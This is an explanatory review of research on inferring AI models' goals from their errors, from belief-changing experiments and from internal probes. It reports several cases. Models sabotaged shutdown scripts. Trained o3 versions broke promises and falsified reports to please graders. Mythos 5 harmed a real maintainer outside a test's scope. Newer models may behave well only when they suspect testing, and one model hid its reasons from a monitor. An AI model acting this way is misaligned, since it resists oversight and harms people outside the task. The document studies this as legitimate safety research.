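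A commenter on RobertM's post adds that random behavior is often the best strategy. A good rock-paper-scissors player, for example, plays each move a third of the time. Some scatter may also be a consistent response to how a question is framed. Hägele and colleagues tested each multiple-choice question with ten different sets of sample questions before it and pooled the answers. A model that reliably changed its answer with the samples would seem erratic, just as the diner would to someone who recorded her desserts but not the menu order.

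*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) suggests that a model may make such mistakes because it lost track of its instructions during a long task, never looked for information it needed, or had the wrong values. It proposes testing for the first cause by repeating the instructions just before the decision and seeing whether the model corrects itself. If it does, it probably had the right goal and forgot part of the task. The article predicts that losing track of instructions is the most common cause of scattered errors in long tasks, but gives no experimental results.

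### How much reassurance scattered errors provide

RobertM also asks why a high share of variance should be comforting. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have very high error-incoherence, but it might still consistently pursue a harmful goal. Hägele's team replied that this would be a much better position, because any unintended goal would probably differ between copies of the model and over time.

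This may be too optimistic when a single figure covers many tasks. Suppose a model makes random mistakes 1% of the time on 999 tasks and deliberately fails the thousandth every time. By the squared-error formula, its error-incoherence across all 1,000 tasks is 0.90, so its failures look mostly random even though the one that matters is completely consistent.

David Johnston, another commenter on RobertM's post, gives the best case for taking the evidence seriously. A very capable system with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue that goal and would have little reason to vary what it did. He mentions a highly consistent failure in which an agent learned to run to the right in a video game instead of collecting a coin. Finding mostly scattered errors is therefore some evidence against the worry that AI systems will become very capable before they acquire the right goals.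 Johnston thinks a fair summary would call it "extremely weak evidence," and the examples above support that judgment.

Hägele and colleagues also expect scattered mistakes on theoretical grounds, because systems that optimize a fixed objective are extremely rare among all the systems that move from one state to another. RobertM answers that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. The reply accepts the comparison and says the point was that any such property takes work to instill. Developers are doing a lot of that work because they want agents that can complete long, difficult tasks.

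Hägele and colleagues acknowledge two further limits that bear on goals. Bias and variance require a well-defined target, such as a correct answer or a passing test, so the method reveals little about open-ended or hidden goals. The training objective may also differ from what the developers want. Hägele and colleagues therefore divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from the intended one. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that when the training objective is badly chosen, this part will dominate as models become more capable, because better training reduces only the other errors. A very capable model would then fail consistently because it would do what its developers had trained it to do.

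After the criticism, one member of the team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. The team then revised its summary to say that the work measured only the makeup of errors.

### Contradictions on clear questions

Varied answers need not be errors, because a question may be ambiguous or the model's goals may not favor one answer over another. In a case Graham and colleagues cite, models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. The sabotage looked like self-preservation, but it mostly disappeared when other researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task.

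Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, so they rarely contradicted themselves on this test. But the questions resemble what developers train models to answer well, so the test may overstate the models' consistency.

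Models with narrow extra training, which researchers often use as stand-ins for AI systems with bad goals, did much worse. One version of GPT-4.1, trained to write insecure code, averaged the equivalent of about 2.4 positions and gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was. It had also become worse at math, which may explain part of this. Another version, trained on details of Adolf Hitler's life, often claimed to be Hitler, but when a user asked "Who am I?", it was just as likely to answer that the user was Hitler. Comparing its answers suggests that it brings up Hitler whatever the question, although a count of the alarming ones would suggest a persona with goals of its own.

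### Comparing the same mistakes across sizes

None of these experiments tests whether a larger model, when it fails, gives the same wrong answer that a small model usually gives. Two models can have the same error-incoherence and make entirely different mistakes. If the larger model corrected most of the small model's errors but still gave the same wrong answer on certain questions, that answer would be a better candidate for something both models were aiming at.

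A consistent mistake could reflect a shared misconception rather than a goal. Hägele and colleagues cite research showing that larger models tend to make more similar errors, even when different companies built them. To tell a misconception from a goal, an experimenter would have to correct the model's belief and see whether its answer changed.

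## Changing what a model believes to find out what it wants

Correcting an agent's belief can reveal its goal because its behavior depends on both. Two agents with different goals will act alike as long as their beliefs make the same action best for both. A new belief may make a different action best for each agent, and their behavior then shows which goal each has.

Suppose an apprentice baker always bakes dark loaves, which both the customers and the head baker who grades her work like. She may be trying to please the head baker or the customers, or she may just have the habit. If she came to believe that the head baker preferred pale loaves but the customers still wanted dark ones, her next batch would help show why she bakes dark loaves.

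### Moving the coin

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and co-workers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it earned a reward for collecting a coin at the right end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran to the right end without collecting the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as having learned to run rightward rather than to seek the coin.

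During training, the goals "get the coin" and "run to the right" predicted the same play. Once the coin was moved, they predicted different play, and the agent still ran to the right. It hadn't lost its skill, so general incompetence doesn't explain the result. But an agent that wanted the coin and still believed it was at the right end would also run there. To rule out that explanation, an experimenter has to change what the agent believes as well as where the coin is.

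### Setting two beliefs against each other

Changing one belief is often not enough to show what an agent wants. If the apprentice hears only that the head baker now likes pale loaves, she may conclude that the customers do too, since he knows them well. She would then bake pale loaves whether she wanted to please him or the customers.

Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer, and it spoiled their early experiments. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European Union law favored a certain style of code. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, so it adopted the style.

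Their solution is to teach the model that two parties want opposite things. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why this helps. Let G be 1 if the apprentice believes that the head baker wants pale loaves and −1 if she believes he wants dark ones. Let C be the same for the customers. If P is the probability that she bakes a pale loaf, suppose that its log-odds are

ln(P / (1 − P)) = h + gG + cC,

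where h is her habit and g and c are the weights she gives to the head baker and the customers.

The right side is h + g − c if she believes that only the head baker wants pale loaves, and h − g + c if she believes that only the customers do. Subtracting the second from the first cancels her habit, h, and leaves 2(g − c), which is positive if she sides with the head baker when the two disagree and negative if she sides with the customers.

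If she assumes they always agree, changing both beliefs together makes a difference of 2(g + c). An apprentice who cares only about the head baker (g = 1, c = 0) then responds exactly like one who cares only about the customers (g = 0, c = 1).

An experimenter can start with identical copies of a language model and train each to hold a different pair of beliefs, which nobody can do with an apprentice.

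### Four stages of one training run

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this method to models' beliefs about graders, the automated processes that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They call a model's tendency to do what it believes the grader rewards reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. They measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior changes with its beliefs about the grader.

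The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in one run of reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. To change a version's beliefs, they trained it further on invented articles, textbooks and memos that presented a false claim as fact. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and an OpenAI leadership that prefers double ones, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They trained each copy on about 4,600 documents about the grader and about 4,600 about the leadership, with matched amounts of text. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, because the copies might have imitated it.

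Putting the claim in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may recognize the claim as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that. An observer who saw only its choice would have thought it cared more about the users.

The main experiment used three choices of programming style that have no right answer, such as which quotation marks to use. The parties were the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union regulation, which served as a control. The researchers trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

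On average, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Results for pairs without the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise, but results were mixed on two of the other sets.

The promise task also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its assignment only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each percentage based on about 300 runs. The last column gives the gap between the two percentages in log-odds.

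| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. On a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

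To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On the short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users seemed to lean slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy, since the original model already favored the grader. That is plausible, but the method could still be wrong about any single model.

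A second check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a setting where they learned to cheat on coding tests. For one stylistic feature, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120B, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately formed the impression that Kimi K2.5 learned less from the training.

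The method assumes that the documents change only the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models before and after this training, and they suspect it also made honesty more salient to the models. They also found that models sometimes recalled a new belief when asked about it but not during a task. A small gap can therefore mean that a model doesn't care about the grader, that it cares equally about both parties, or that it failed to recall what the documents taught it.

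The experimenter must also assume that the model acts sensibly on what it believes, because a model that had the opposite goal and chose the actions that served it worst would produce the same gap.

### When the goal moves with the training

The simplest interpretation of the o3 results is that training changed the model's goals. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly, so a habit of working out what that will be increases reward in many tasks. The same training that improves a model's skill can strengthen that habit.

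Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations, including that later versions might absorb the documents better, or might reason for longer and so have more chance to remember them. They concluded that none adequately accounted for the results.

Less noise is another possible explanation. In the apprentice's formula, an agent that chooses less randomly has larger values of h, g and c, even if their proportions stay the same. The pairs without the grader can't rule this out, because if a model gives users and leadership equal weight, the gap in those pairs is zero however noisy its choices are.

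The promise task gives a better check. The early version's figures imply a habit of h ≈ −0.78, and the gap between its two conditions grew by a factor of about 5.6. If falling noise were the only change, h would have grown by the same factor, to about −4.4, and the late version would have broken its promise in roughly 9% of runs under one belief and 0.2% under the other. The actual rates were 87% and 9%. Something besides the noise must therefore have changed, though less noise combined with a stronger habit of finishing tasks could still produce these figures.

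Alternatively, the early version may have had no settled attitude to the grader because it barely had a concept of a grader. In that case, the training either gave the model a new goal or extended an old one to something it had only just learned about. We can't tell from the model's choices which of these descriptions is correct.

The distinction hardly matters for prediction. An observer who knew only the early version would have expected the late version to break the promise in 24% to 40% of runs, with the grader's wishes making a modest difference. That estimate would have been far too low under one belief and too high under the other. Modeling how errors shrink would not have corrected it, because the early version's choices contain little sign of the goal that later mattered most.

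Methods that learn from an improving agent usually assume that its goal stays fixed while its errors change. That assumption is more reasonable when the same version of a model becomes more capable because it has more time to think. When the improvement comes from further training, an observer needs to measure the goal again at each stage. The o3 results come from one run of one model and mostly from short programming tasks, so they show that a goal can change during further training but not how often this happens.

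Even a reliable gap in the grader's favor would not fully identify the late version's goal. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek approval so that its developers don't modify it. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

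Another change of belief might separate some of these possibilities. Convincing a model that its scores will no longer affect it or anything else it cares about would remove its reason to please the grader if it wanted only to avoid modification, but not if it valued high scores in themselves.

### A model that said its target was simulated

The same question came up about a real incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful action against a software maintainer during a cybersecurity test with internet access. The maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which ran the test, could not at first determine to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting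 incident* (2026), the model exceeded the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs.

If Mythos 5 acted as it did only because it thought the maintainer was not a real person, correcting this belief should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation.

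When a long task involves more text than a model can handle at once, the model summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the harmful step and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the internet was real. They then let Mythos 5 continue while another program simulated the results of its actions. They also gave it the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

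Once there were about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. Yet it went ahead in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to proceed, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

The result is strong evidence against an innocent mistake that accurate information would have corrected, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5 wanted to hurt anyone. The researchers think it was probably trying to complete the assigned task, though they find this difficult to establish. The effect of the explicit ban fits their view, because a model that pursues its task by any means not forbidden would ignore facts about the maintainer but usually obey a ban.

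But the additions may not have changed the belief that guided the model while it worked. Järviniemi and colleagues inferred the model's beliefs partly from its answers to direct questions, and a model may treat a question differently from a task. In some runs, Mythos 5 still described the maintainer as simulated even though the summary stated that he was real.

The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning," in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it carry on. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was himself an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments they found favored the conclusion that he was simulated, whereas if the errors were random, some would have favored the opposite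 one. Mythos 5 also used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't seem to explain them.

This possibility is a problem for any test that works by changing beliefs, because these tests rely on goals and beliefs being separate inputs to a choice. If an agent's goal affects what it believes, the experimenter can control the evidence it receives but not the belief it forms. Mythos 5 may have held a mistaken belief because of its goal, in which case its behavior can't simply be attributed to one or the other. Højmark and colleagues' document training may reduce this problem, because it aims to implant the belief itself instead of offering evidence for it, but a model could still reason its way around an implanted belief.

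In many runs, the models expressed no belief about harm. When the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested went ahead, they explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often went ahead in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. The size of this mismatch depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of it in just three models, including Mythos 5.

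Anthropic has described four other incidents in which Claude at first seems more likely to have held a mistaken belief. Its instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues report that even in these incidents, Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning was biased toward treating its targets as simulated.

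### Newer models and the belief that they are being tested

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested models in 100 invented scenarios that gave them an opportunity for similar misconduct, and the newer Claude models behaved better. Mythos 5 attempted the most serious step in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. An observer might conclude that Anthropic had corrected the model's goal.

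However, the newer models were also much more likely to reason that someone might be testing their alignment, while Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have better goals, or they may have the same goals but now suspect a test. The researchers can't confidently distinguish between these explanations.

The OpenAI models show how a lack of opportunity can hide a goal. GPT-5.5 never attempted the most serious step, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. But when GPT-5.5 stopped short, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was practical obstacles, not that the action was wrong. Its record is therefore weak evidence that it would have held back if the step had been easier. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

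If researchers could convince a newer Claude model that nobody was testing it, a change in its behavior would suggest that its restraint depended on being observed. Højmark and colleagues propose using document training for this, because telling the model in a prompt that it is not being tested may make it suspicious. They are unsure whether the method will work on future models, which may recognize that someone has altered their beliefs.

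### Reading beliefs from inside the model

Arghal and colleagues looked for evidence beyond a model's behavior, which includes its answers and written reasoning. They trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B, the model from their maze experiments. A probe is a small program that predicts a fact about the model's situation from its activations, the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer.

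The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and plans for several moves ahead. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this information. Its activations contained more about the general layout and longer plans before the model reasoned in writing, and more about the next move afterwards.

With a decoded map, an observer can judge a move by what the model seems to believe. Suppose the goal is in the top right corner and the model heads for the bottom right. If the map places the goal in the bottom right, the model is probably pursuing the goal but is mistaken about where it is. If the map is correct, the model may be planning badly or aiming for something else.

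The same approach might explain why the model picks up useless keys. In one set of mazes, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a key on it that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of them, compared with 75.5% in identical mazes without the key. If a probe showed that the model represented a locked door that wasn't there, picking up the key would look like a sensible response to a false belief. If the model represented the maze correctly, it would more likely be attracted to keys or have a habit of treating them as useful.

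Probes require their own assumptions. Arghal and colleagues knew what to train the probes to find because they had chosen the goal square and told the model to go there. A probe can show that the model's activations contain the location of that square, but not that the model wants to reach it, since a model trying to avoid the square would need the same information. The observer must also assume that the model uses the information the probe detects.

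Altering an internal representation tests that last assumption. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which steering the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. This is good evidence that the representation affected what the model did. But Højmark and colleagues treat it as evidence that the model was aware of the grader, not as a measurement of reward-seeking, because a model may take a grader into account without wanting its approval.

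Smith and colleagues are more doubtful about the project, and suggest that what a current model believes and wants may have no determinate answer. One difficulty is that a reflex can look like a strategy. In their example, a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly skeptical, reflex becomes the more likely explanation.

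One case involves a language model that summarized loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It could have been hiding its reasons from the monitor or have simply acquired a habit of harsher wording. To find out which, one could train the model to believe that the monitor was no longer running. If it then mentioned nationality openly, it had probably been hiding its reasons. If its summaries stayed the same, a habit would be more likely, provided the model had accepted the new belief.

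Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison between closely related situations, but warn that a prompt can change a model's beliefs in ways the experimenter didn't intend. An apparent lie may be an honest statement of what the model believes in that context. Mythos 5's answer may also have been honest, since the model could have believed the maintainer was real when it answered the question and simulated when it returned to its task.

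Researchers could test that explanation directly with a probe that tracked this belief while the model worked. But to train the probe, they would need examples in which they already knew whether the model believed someone was real, and they can't safely rely on the model's own statements for that.
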